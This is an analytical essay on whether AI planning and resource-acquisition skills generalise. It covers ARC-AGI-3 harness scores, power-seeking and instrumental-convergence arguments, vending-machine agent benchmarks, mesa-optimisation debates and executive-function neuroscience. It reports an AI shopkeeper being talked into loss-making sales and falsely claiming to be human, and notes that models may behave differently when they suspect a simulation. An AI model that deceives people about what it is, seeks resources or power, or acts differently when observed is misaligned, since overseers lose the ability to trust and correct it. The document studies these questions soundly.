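The newsletter writer Alberto points out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 came only three months after GPT-5.5. The squared formula makes the rise look steeper than a simple count of actions would, since halving the actions on a level can quadruple the score. Still, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track events.

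Astra also has a second score, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The table shows the scores for different amounts of thinking:

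| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra has to discover the same rules with either harness, so it is clearly able to explore these games well. It does much worse when it loses the reasoning behind its earlier moves. More thinking helps a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other one. The Standard tests cost about $26,000 with maximum effort and $48,000 with medium effort, because Astra needed fewer moves when it thought more.

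Keeping past reasoning had already helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI got 38.3% from it with similar settings, compared with 7.8% under the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings are fair if any customer can use them, but a harness built for the benchmark is not. Researchers found that with a hand-written harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's writers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness supplied knowledge that the model should have had to discover. Retained reasoning contains only what the model has worked out for itself, so the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do, while the Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

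Neither score shows how general the skill is, because a model can also do well if it has practised on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have already known them from similar games. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. His results are for Opus 5, not Astra, but such training could explain a high score by either model. A planner that recognises the rules at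 once has little need to explore, but it will have to explore when it doesn't recognise them.

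## Acquiring resources

The organiser with 13 guests had good reason to secure a budget before knowing which plan would work, because money would help with nearly any plan. Writers on AI risk often make the same point about any agent with any goal. But having a reason to get something doesn't make an agent good at getting it. Few people know how to earn a million pounds, although almost everyone could use it.

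Two claims need testing. The first is that resources are useful for most goals, which gives agents a reason to acquire them. The second is that acquiring them takes the same skill in every domain. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first claim, and their arguments don't settle the second.

### Useful for almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in 2012. Bostrom called a goal convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. According to *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri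 Gallow, both held that even an agent whose desires are unknown to us will probably want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. In a small example that shows the core of it, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room from which it can reach any one of three outcomes, and the right door leads to a single outcome. We don't know what the agent wants, so we can treat the values of the four outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best (ignoring ties), and three of them are behind the left door, so the left door is the best choice for three quarters of goals.

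The theorem holds even without independent draws. Any goal can be rearranged by reassigning its values among the outcomes. For example, if a goal values the four outcomes at 9, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 possible arrangements, and 18 of them put the 9 behind the left door. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

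In Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one outcome, "game over", while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of scoring the game, including ones very different from the real one.

The theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem also applies only to agents that always choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the agent toward different outcomes. Turner later became less impressed with the original result. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of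 it, calling the account correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning.

### Useful to have but not worth pursuing

Gallow objects that Bostrom too quickly infers that an agent will pursue what would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might fail anyway. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources first would delay the delivery.

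Adding a cost to the example with two doors shows how much this matters. Suppose that the values of the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that going through the left door costs the agent c. The chance that the left door is still the better choice is

3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

With a cost of 0.25, the probability that the agent chooses the room with three outcomes over the single outcome is almost exactly one half. Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost. He replies that a cost is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says its costs are low is already assuming something about its desires.

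Gallow also calculated what an agent with randomly chosen desires would prefer. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are, so it has no bias toward resources. He does find a bias toward options that lead to more choices. In one of his examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes, the first is the best one time in five, so the agent will wait four times in five. The two doors work the same way, so Gallow and Turner disagree less about the mathematics than about what follows from it.

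Gallow thinks a bias toward more choices implies little about resources or survival, because more choices can come with fewer resources or a lower chance of survival. He imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and that gets the same choice again each time it survives. The bias makes the agent likely to play.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem depends on how one counts outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown outcome with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. By the same theorem, Dreamland would then be best for most goals. In the example with two doors, splitting the outcome on the right into ten versions would leave the left door best for only 3 goals in 13. A natural reply is that a sensible agent would value the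 ten versions about equally, so they shouldn't count as ten. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that accepting it means giving up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim against both philosophers. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers a wider range in every direction than another, an agent with almost any goal will prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. He suggests that more money, energy or computing power could have this effect, but warns that this is an idealisation, because most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

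Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected result for two types of agent, if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0:

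| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Only one outcome is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, and one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the best case. Near-absolute power would suit both types. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a real chance of gaining such power than to agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

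Most goals give an agent some reason to acquire resources if it has to give up little for them, but how much it will give up depends on its goals and its alternatives.

### Knowing how to get them

These arguments all assume that the agent is competent. Turner's agent knows what is behind each door and never makes a mistake, and Tarsney's agent always picks the option with the highest expected value. Even if most agents would take money when they could get it, that is no evidence that an agent that has learned to make money from software could also win a research grant.

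Resources and the ways to get them differ a lot between domains:

| Domain | Typical resources | Ways to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Pieces, well-placed squares, time on the clock | Attack two pieces at once, so that the opponent can save only one |
| Laboratory | Grants, specimens, time on shared instruments | Convince reviewers with early results, or find someone who can supply squid |
| Firm | Cash, credit, stock, staff | Sell for more than the goods cost, bargain with suppliers, persuade a bank |

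The description "get what your plans will need" fits all three. They may also share a procedure, which is to find the resource that limits the plan, compare ways of getting more of it, and stop when more would no longer help. A chess player who gives up her queen to force checkmate and a founder who spends her savings on a first shipment both understand that the point of gathering resources is to use them.

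But someone who follows the procedure still has to do most of the work, such as seeing that a knight can attack two pieces at once or knowing what grant reviewers find convincing. Running a laboratory and running a firm are more like each other than like chess, because both depend on persuading people who control money. Practice at grant applications could plausibly help with loan applications, just as executives who change firms might take some of their skill with them. That would be fairly near transfer, though, and chess doesn't require persuasion.

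### Money, compute and trust

The best argument for treating resource acquisition as domain-general is that some resources are useful in almost any domain, even if the skill used to acquire them is narrow. A planner can use money, compute and trust to get many other things, while a captured bishop is useful only in the game in which it was captured. Someone who knows only how to sell carpets can use her earnings to pay a surgeon, a plumber and a pilot.

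AI systems can make similar conversions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines that the company installed in offices and put language models in charge of. The models can't physically restock the machines, but they can pay Andon Labs to do it. AI systems can also convert compute into better performance. For example, GPT-6 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3 with more thinking. Trust gives access to things other people own, such as a house key.

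Acquiring resources matters for safety even if planning skills don't transfer, because a system with one profitable skill might be able to hire people or other AI systems with the skills it lacks.

Conversion has limits. Buying well takes some knowledge, since the carpet seller has to tell a good surgeon from a bad one. Even the largest grant can't buy an idea that nobody has had. Trust is also often specific. A laboratory may rely completely on a technician's measurements, but that won't persuade her bank to lend her money.

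### Language models as shopkeepers

Money can buy many other resources, so it is useful to measure how well language models can earn it. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine. Each task is very simple because the test was designed to measure whether a model could stay coherent over a long period. Performance often got worse as the simulation went on. *Vending-Bench* also warns that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources has both good and harmful uses.

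The current edition of Vending-Bench is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. It manages stock, orders and prices, pays daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro beat the earlier models but still made far less than that. Andon Labs thought models were getting better at staying coherent but still lacked some of the analytical skills the business required.

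AI agents face other problems in real shops. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's follow-up that December, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shopkeeper lost money over time. Mischievous employees talked it into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

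A model that can do school mathematics can work out that selling a cube for less than it cost loses money, but the shopkeeper seems to have lacked the ability to turn customers down. A habit of agreeing to requests is often useful in an assistant but can ruin a shop, so what a model carries over from one domain to another may be a liability. Even in one small store, acquiring resources takes several skills, and a model can be good at some and terrible at others.

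Newer models have not always done well in real businesses either. *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary of Andon Labs' work by the software company ZenML, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 leads the simulated test and that a Gemini model lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model took over. One café is weak evidence about either model, since nobody can rerun the same months with a different manager. A simulation can be rerun, but a model may realise that it is in one and behave differently. Andon Labs now tries to avoid both problems by copying the state of a real business into a simulation and continuing from there.

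A final bank balance is also a poor guide to which skills a model has. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark with vending machines at several sites, therefore measures different parts of the work at each site and compares performance at different scales. Other recent benchmarks cover a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a group of online stores that share a warehouse. Testing the same models on all of them would show whether models that run vending machines well also tend to run supermarkets well. To test transfer, researchers would have to train a model on vending machines and see whether it got better at running the supermarket. Both tasks are in retail, so a much harder test would be whether the same training helped the model win a research grant.

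## The argument that learning produces one reusable planner

Training a model on vending machines may or may not make it better at running a supermarket. Some writers on AI risk think there is good reason to expect that it will, even before anyone does the experiment. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Steering problems in different domains share structure.
2. A compact procedure can exploit that structure.
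3. Training on varied tasks favours one compact general procedure over many special ones.
4. The system can then aim that procedure at new goals and in new domains.

The first two premises would give only a shared procedure, which STRIPS planners already have. A transferable skill requires all four.

### No cortex for designing cars

In a 2021 conversation with Ngo about what steering problems might have in common, Yudkowsky described them as searches for something that leads to a high-scoring result. He said that mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that scientists who design experiments have to plan and judge which information is worth having.

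Yudkowsky first made his remark that humans have no Car Design Cortex when arguing against the economist Robin Hanson. According to him, Hanson expected AI to need training in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky thought the language model GPT-3 had since generalised even more than he had predicted.

He also compared general skill to driving red and blue cars, which is Arbital's example of tasks too alike to count as separate domains. If a system can drive red cars, developers could train it to refuse to drive blue ones, but it would still be able to.

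The lack of a Car Design Cortex shows that evolution didn't give people a special organ for designing cars, but they may still learn car design as a separate skill over years of training. The example of red and blue cars also doesn't show that proving theorems and managing people are just as similar. Yudkowsky himself granted that an AI might prove a hard theorem by combining a huge memory for shallow patterns with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do.

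### No free lunch

One objection to the idea of shared structure is mathematical. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies programs that look for a good option by trying one after another. It proves that, averaged over all possible problems, any two such programs do equally well after trying the same number of different options. A program that beats random guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than it, on average, on the rest.

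For example, suppose a driver needs a spare part and has time to visit two of three shops. Each shop either has the part or doesn't, so there are eight possible problems. In four of them, shops A and B match: both have the part or neither does. The table shows in how many problems she finds it:

| | Visits A and B | Visits A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B match (4 problems) | 2 | 3 |
| A and B differ (4 problems) | 4 | 3 |
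| All 8 problems | 6 | 6 |

If she knows that A and B share a supplier, she should visit A and C. If all eight problems are equally likely, her choice makes no difference. Wolpert and Macready conclude more generally that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is likely to be given.

The usual reply is that real-world problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this reply precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, but most strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the chance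 that a program at least k bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for k = 21.

Real data are usually much more compressible than that. The team also turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and online clicks, into images and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned from the tables even though the tables had no spatial structure, and the team proved that much of what the networks learned would hold for new cases.

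Theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some learners do better than others on average if simple problems are more likely than complex ones. It also describes algorithms that do very well on every structured problem of the type it studies, but they are computable only in the limit, so no real computer could finish running them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the No Free Lunch theorems' assumption that all problems are equally likely absurd for real situations, because the world is highly structured.

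The no-free-lunch theorems therefore don't refute the first premise. But two problems can each be simple without being alike. Chess openings and grant applications may both follow patterns, but knowing one may not help with the other. Goldblum and colleagues also studied prediction rather than steering. They showed that one network design can learn about many subjects, but they didn't show that a network trained on flight delays will learn about clicks any faster.

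### New goals and new environments

Wentworth describes a shared planner more specifically, as a general-purpose search that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan for reaching it. He calls this search retargetable because the same process works for different goals. It is also recursive, meaning that it can call itself to solve part of a problem. While planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for instance, it can use the same method to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

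The search needs heuristics to be fast enough. A busy person planning a trip to the grocery store might first find a gap in their calendar, then choose the store closest to where they will be. Looking for a gap first also works for meetings, workouts and films. Similarly, straight-line distance is a useful guide for road trips between most pairs of towns.

Wentworth observes that such heuristics depend a lot on the environment but little on the goal. He explains that many constraints, such as the laws of physics, working hours and budget, stay the same whatever someone wants to do. *Searching for Search*, an essay by NicholasKees and janus (2022), makes a similar point about long-distance travel, which usually involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

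This is a good argument for reuse across goals within one environment, but not across environments. Someone with plenty of free time gains little from checking their calendar first, and straight-line distance doesn't help someone moderate an online debate.

To argue that a planner can be reused across environments, Wentworth also needs to claim that it can generate new heuristics in each one. He points out that one general way to do this is to drop some constraints and solve the easier problem, as STRIPS planners do. But the planner has to know the constraints before it can drop any. For example, a moderator who doesn't know why people quarrel can't simplify the problem by ignoring some of the causes. So even if the general procedure is compact, most of the work in a new environment could be learning the constraints.

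The difference also matters for safety. A system that can reuse its planner for different goals can competently pursue an unwanted goal in the environment it was trained in. But to outwit people, a system trained only on software would need a planner that also works in other environments.

### Short programs and fast ones

Alice memorised her routes and Beth learned a map. Comparing how much each has to store shows why training might favour a general procedure. Suppose their town has 1,000 junctions, each connected to four others. A list of the first turn for every trip would need 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries. A map needs only 4,000, plus a short procedure for finding routes. The map takes less storage only if there are many trips to learn, so the argument requires varied tasks.

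Wentworth thinks that training tends to find the compact solution, the one that depends on fewer of the neural network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other parameters can take any value, so more settings of the whole network produce that solution. Suppose a network has 20 parameters with two possible values each. A solution that fixes five of them works with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings, while one that fixes ten works with 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a random choice of settings is 32 times as likely to produce the first.

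Some evidence suggests that neural networks are biased toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate. Even untrained language models with random parameters gave higher probability to simpler sequences. But a network can produce simple sequences without containing a planner.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that the compactness argument confuses short programs with fast ones. (Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts their parameters in many small steps.) Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs. Programmers often write short programs because their own time is more valuable than the computer's. Training instead selects for the best approximate solution possible with a fixed amount of computation. In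 Vendrov's example, the network can perform at most 50 steps in a row.

Beth's map is 250 times smaller than Alice's list, but Beth may have to check hundreds of junctions to find a route, while Alice only has to look up one entry. A network with limited resources might do better to use them to remember good responses.

Vendrov accepts that training might produce search for some tasks, such as random mazes, which have few regularities to memorise. He also warns against using human evolution as a guide. The genome is too small to store detailed instructions for behaviour, so evolution had to favour compact solutions, but modern networks have no such bottleneck. Ngo raised the same bottleneck with Yudkowsky, who agreed that it had made people better at novel tasks. Human generality is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

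Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov means evaluating many candidates and returning the best one. Wentworth replied that this is only the brute-force version, and that people facing hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a later essay, suggests that looking for search inside networks may not be worthwhile because the concept is so troublesome. Vendrov's worry about computation still applies to Wentworth's kind of search, because working out subproblems on the spot takes steps that a stored habit doesn't need.

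*Searching for Search* adds an objection about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Information in a transformer passes through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters. If a search needs to judge several possible moves one after another, the network has to learn the same judgement again in each layer that uses it. Each copy needs its own parameters, so recursion loses much of its advantage in compactness. The essay suggests that transformers may use a large bag of heuristics instead.

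von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, propose almost the opposite. They hypothesise that transformers perform well because their design favours learned optimisation within a single pass through the network.

Both objections about computation are weaker for today's reasoning models. A model that writes out its working runs the same layers again for every word and can use what it has already written. It can therefore take far more steps than one pass allows, and reuse the same parameters at each step. Each step still takes time and computing power, so stored habits will often be the better choice for familiar tasks.

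### An agent that forgets what it is doing

Even a varied set of tasks may leave out something that a general planner needs. Ngo's imagined agent trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days, and it loses track of its work after a week. Ngo's explanation was that long-term memory is a specific skill that the agent had never practised. The agent could still have this problem after training on experiments in 50 sciences if they were all short.

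Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold increase either, but Ngo said that would surprise him a little.

A 30-day month is 90 times as long as an eight-hour day, so they disagreed less about this example than one might expect. However, an agent that can use more text won't necessarily keep a project on course, since it could have its whole record available and still fail to notice that it had wandered from the original question. METR has measured growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete, but this doesn't settle the matter, because AI companies also train their models on software tasks.

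### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

The last premise, that a system can aim its planner at new domains, relies heavily on the human example. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that humans aren't general. The group, which includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thinks people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. Evolution made us good at a limited set of tasks that helped us survive. In the group's view, Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers can run programs that play much better.

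They also argue that limited resources give specialists an advantage. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but it can cause "negative transfer" when they compete for space in the network. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would predict the shapes as well as AlphaFold does.

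These are better arguments about peak performance than about transfer. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are limited at chess, but not whether his planning skills would help him run a business. And a generalist can lose to every specialist and still benefit from shared training. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of training for 20 tasks. Twenty separate systems would get five hours each. If the developer instead spent 60 hours on training that helped with every task, and then two hours on each task, every task would benefit from 62 hours. A specialist with all 100 hours would probably still be better at its one task.

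Whether those 60 shared hours exist depends on how much structure the tasks share, so this argument returns to the first premise. Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. They recommend world models, which let a system simulate what would happen, partly because these help with planning and with tasks the system has not practised. They don't claim that tasks have nothing in common, and their view is compatible with a reusable planner, provided it isn't expected to be equally good at everything.

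Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have defended human generality by arguing that the brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder's group replies that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

### All or nothing

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that general planning is all or nothing. He compares it to Turing-completeness, a machine's ability to run any program given enough memory and time. A machine either has this ability or lacks it, and even very simple machines can have it.

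In his view, a general mind must be able to build a model of any new environment, and it must have a planning algorithm that can use any such model straight away. A mind with only the first ability could understand something new but would need practice before it could use that understanding. If he is right, a planner that could invent new fields of mathematics would also have the planning ability needed for deception, although it might not know enough about people to deceive them.

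His example is a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses. They read the rules and have an hour to think before playing an opponent who moves at random. Without playing a game, they can work out that the centre square is valuable, and they should win easily. This is a good example of planning without practice in that game, but the person has probably played other board games and already understands turns, lines and blocking. The example therefore doesn't show whether they are using a universal planner or skills that carry over between similar games.

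A critic replied in the comments that universality is easy to achieve but does little by itself. A universal machine can run an excellent chess program, but somebody still has to find that program. Finding it may take trial and error, training on many examples, or knowledge accumulated over generations. The critic thought many animals might have much the same basic machinery as humans, and that humans pulled ahead because language let them store and share what they learned.

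Ruthenis accepted that animals might have the general algorithm but less impressive knowledge for it to work on. He also said the algorithm becomes useful only when it can draw on a complicated model of the world and a set of heuristics. So even if he is right about the threshold, an AI could cross it and still plan badly in any domain it knows little about.

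## Executive function and the brain's multiple-demand network

If people have one general planner, their test scores and brains should show signs of it. The closest thing psychologists have studied is executive function, the control processes that hold goals in mind, suppress distractions and switch between tasks. Anyone carrying out a plan needs these. The organiser with 13 guests has to remember which nights the hostel offered, ignore messages about the catering, and switch between phoning hosts and comparing prices.

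### Updating, shifting and inhibition

Much of the research builds on a 2000 study by Akira Miyake and colleagues. According to *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, they gave college students several tests of each of three abilities: updating (replacing outdated items in working memory), shifting (switching between two tasks), and inhibition (stopping an automatic response).

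*The contribution of latent factors of executive functioning to mind wandering* names one test each for updating, shifting and inhibition. The updating test is the letter-memory task, in which people see a series of letters and keep track of the last few. The shifting test is the number-letter task, in which they alternate between judging a number and judging a letter. The inhibition test is the stop-signal task, in which they press a button as fast as they can but have to hold back when a signal appears.

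A score on any one test also depends on other things, so someone who is quick with letters will do well at letter memory without being especially good at updating. Miyake's team therefore used three tests per ability and used statistics to extract what the three had in common, called a latent variable. According to *Binet's Error*, the correlations between the three latent variables ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, so each ability accounted for about 18% to 40% of the variation in another. Miyake's team described this as "unity and diversity", meaning that the abilities overlap but are not the same.

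Shifting and inhibition also predicted performance on different tasks. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* reports that among the 137 people in the study, those who were better at shifting made fewer errors of one type on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, people have to discover a rule for sorting cards, and the rule later changes without warning. The error is to keep using the old rule, which is a simple failure to replan. Inhibition predicted performance on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, perhaps because a move that looks like progress can get in the way later, as in the Sussman anomaly. So replanning and planning ahead seem to draw on somewhat different abilities, at least in these two tasks.

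*Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* describes a later revision of the model, in which all nine tests share a common factor. Updating and shifting also have their own factors, but inhibition does not. Several other studies also failed to find a distinct inhibition factor. One plausible reason is that resisting a tempting response mostly requires remembering the goal of the task, which all nine tests require.

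The common factor looks more like a general skill than anything else in this work, but it describes scores without explaining what produces them. If some students slept badly or didn't care about the tests, they would do worse on all nine, which would also raise the correlations.

### The same regions in one person's brain

Brain scans can show more directly whether different tasks use the same parts of the brain. In 2010, the neuroscientist John Duncan gave the name "multiple-demand" to a set of regions that become more active in many kinds of demanding task. They lie on the outer and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, in the insula (a fold of cortex hidden beneath them), and along a groove in the parietal lobe, toward the top and back of the head.

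Most of the early evidence came from averaging the scans of many people, which can produce overlap where none exists. Suppose that two tasks activate neighbouring spots along a strip of brain, and that the strip sits slightly differently in each person's head:

| | Task A activates | Task B activates |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Spot 1 | Spot 2 |
| Second person | Spot 2 | Spot 3 |
| Third person | Spot 3 | Spot 4 |
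| All three combined | Spots 1 to 3 | Spots 2 to 4 |

The combined map has both tasks activating spots 2 and 3, though nobody in the group used the same spot for both.

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, avoided this problem by looking for overlap within each person. They scanned 40 people who read sentences or strings of made-up words and then said whether a particular word had appeared. Made-up words are harder to remember, so the researchers marked the places in each brain that were more active for them than for sentences. They then checked whether the same places were more active in the harder versions of six other tasks, each done by 13 to 16 of the participants. The tasks were adding numbers, remembering positions in a grid, remembering digits, and three conflict tasks, including the two in which Fu's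 team later recorded error-signalling neurons.

In most of the regions, activity rose with difficulty in at least six of the seven tasks. Language regions, some of which lie right next to the network, responded weakly or not at all to the same kinds of demand. Parts of the temporal lobes that the researchers chose as a comparison showed no consistent effect of difficulty. The tasks therefore activate overlapping areas in specific parts of the brain, though brain scans can't show whether they activate the same individual neurons there.

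Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, drew a much finer map using scans of 449 people. They divided each side of each person's cortex into 180 areas, based on features such as thickness, connections and activity. They then compared harder and easier versions of a memory task and of a reasoning task about shapes and textures, and compared spoken arithmetic with listening to stories. In all three comparisons, 27 areas on each side were more active in the more demanding condition. The ten of these that responded most strongly formed a core. The core areas are scattered across the brain, but their activity also rose and fell together while people rested.

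The finer map also showed that, although all 27 areas took part in every task, each task had its own reliable pattern of stronger and weaker activity. Assem and colleagues compared these patterns in two separate groups of 210 people. The two groups' patterns for the same task correlated at over 0.98, while patterns for different tasks correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

Even identical patterns of activity wouldn't show that the regions handle information from different tasks in the same way. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* points out that a shared region could represent the same information from hearing and sight with either one common code or two unrelated ones. Its results suggest that the coding depends partly on which sense is involved.

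### What damage to the network does

A scan can show that a region is active during a task but not that the task depends on it. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, therefore studied 80 people with lasting brain damage. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with timed puzzles such as finding the odd one out among shapes or sets of letters. They used each patient's age and score on a word test that brain damage tends to affect less to estimate how well the patient would have done on the puzzles before the damage.

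They then used scans of healthy people to work out how much of each patient's damage probably fell inside the multiple-demand network and how much inside the language network. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.304), while damage to the language network made no detectable difference (0.043). The patients also took a verbal fluency test, in which they listed as many words as they could that began with a given letter. Those with more damage to the language network did worse (−0.275), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict worse fluency.

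This rules out the explanation that any damage makes people worse at everything. But the correlation of −0.304 is modest, accounting for only about 9% of the variation between patients. The fluency result is also less striking than it looks, because the researchers had subtracted the part of each fluency score that fluid intelligence could explain. They also excluded people with obvious language loss, which may have made any effect of language damage on the puzzles harder to see.

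An earlier study by Woolgar's team, *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), also found that damage inside the network predicted the loss and damage outside it did not. However, it used the same 80 patients, so it is not independent support. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) provides some independent support. In 241 other patients, lower general intelligence was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and the fibres connecting them. In contrast, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* found that mainly the right frontal lobe mattered, with only a weak contribution from the parietal lobe. The lesion findings consistently suggest that some frontal regions are important for solving new problems, but they conflict on whether the whole network is.

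### Assembling a task from parts

Duncan's explanation is that the network puts together the information each step of a task needs. When the organiser calls a host, for example, she needs the host's number, the dates, the number of guests without beds and the question about the stairs. Most of this is useless for the next step, which needs other information. Assem, Duncan and colleagues propose that the network selects such pieces from other brain systems and binds them into the right roles for the current step. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* calls the result a "current mental program".

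The account fits several findings. Activity in these regions increases as people receive new instructions for a task, and it stays higher. Neurons in the corresponding regions of monkeys' brains change what they respond to, to match what the current step requires. People with major frontal lobe damage often show goal neglect, breaking a rule of the task even though they understand it. If the network assembles the program, such a patient could know the rule without it becoming part of what they do.

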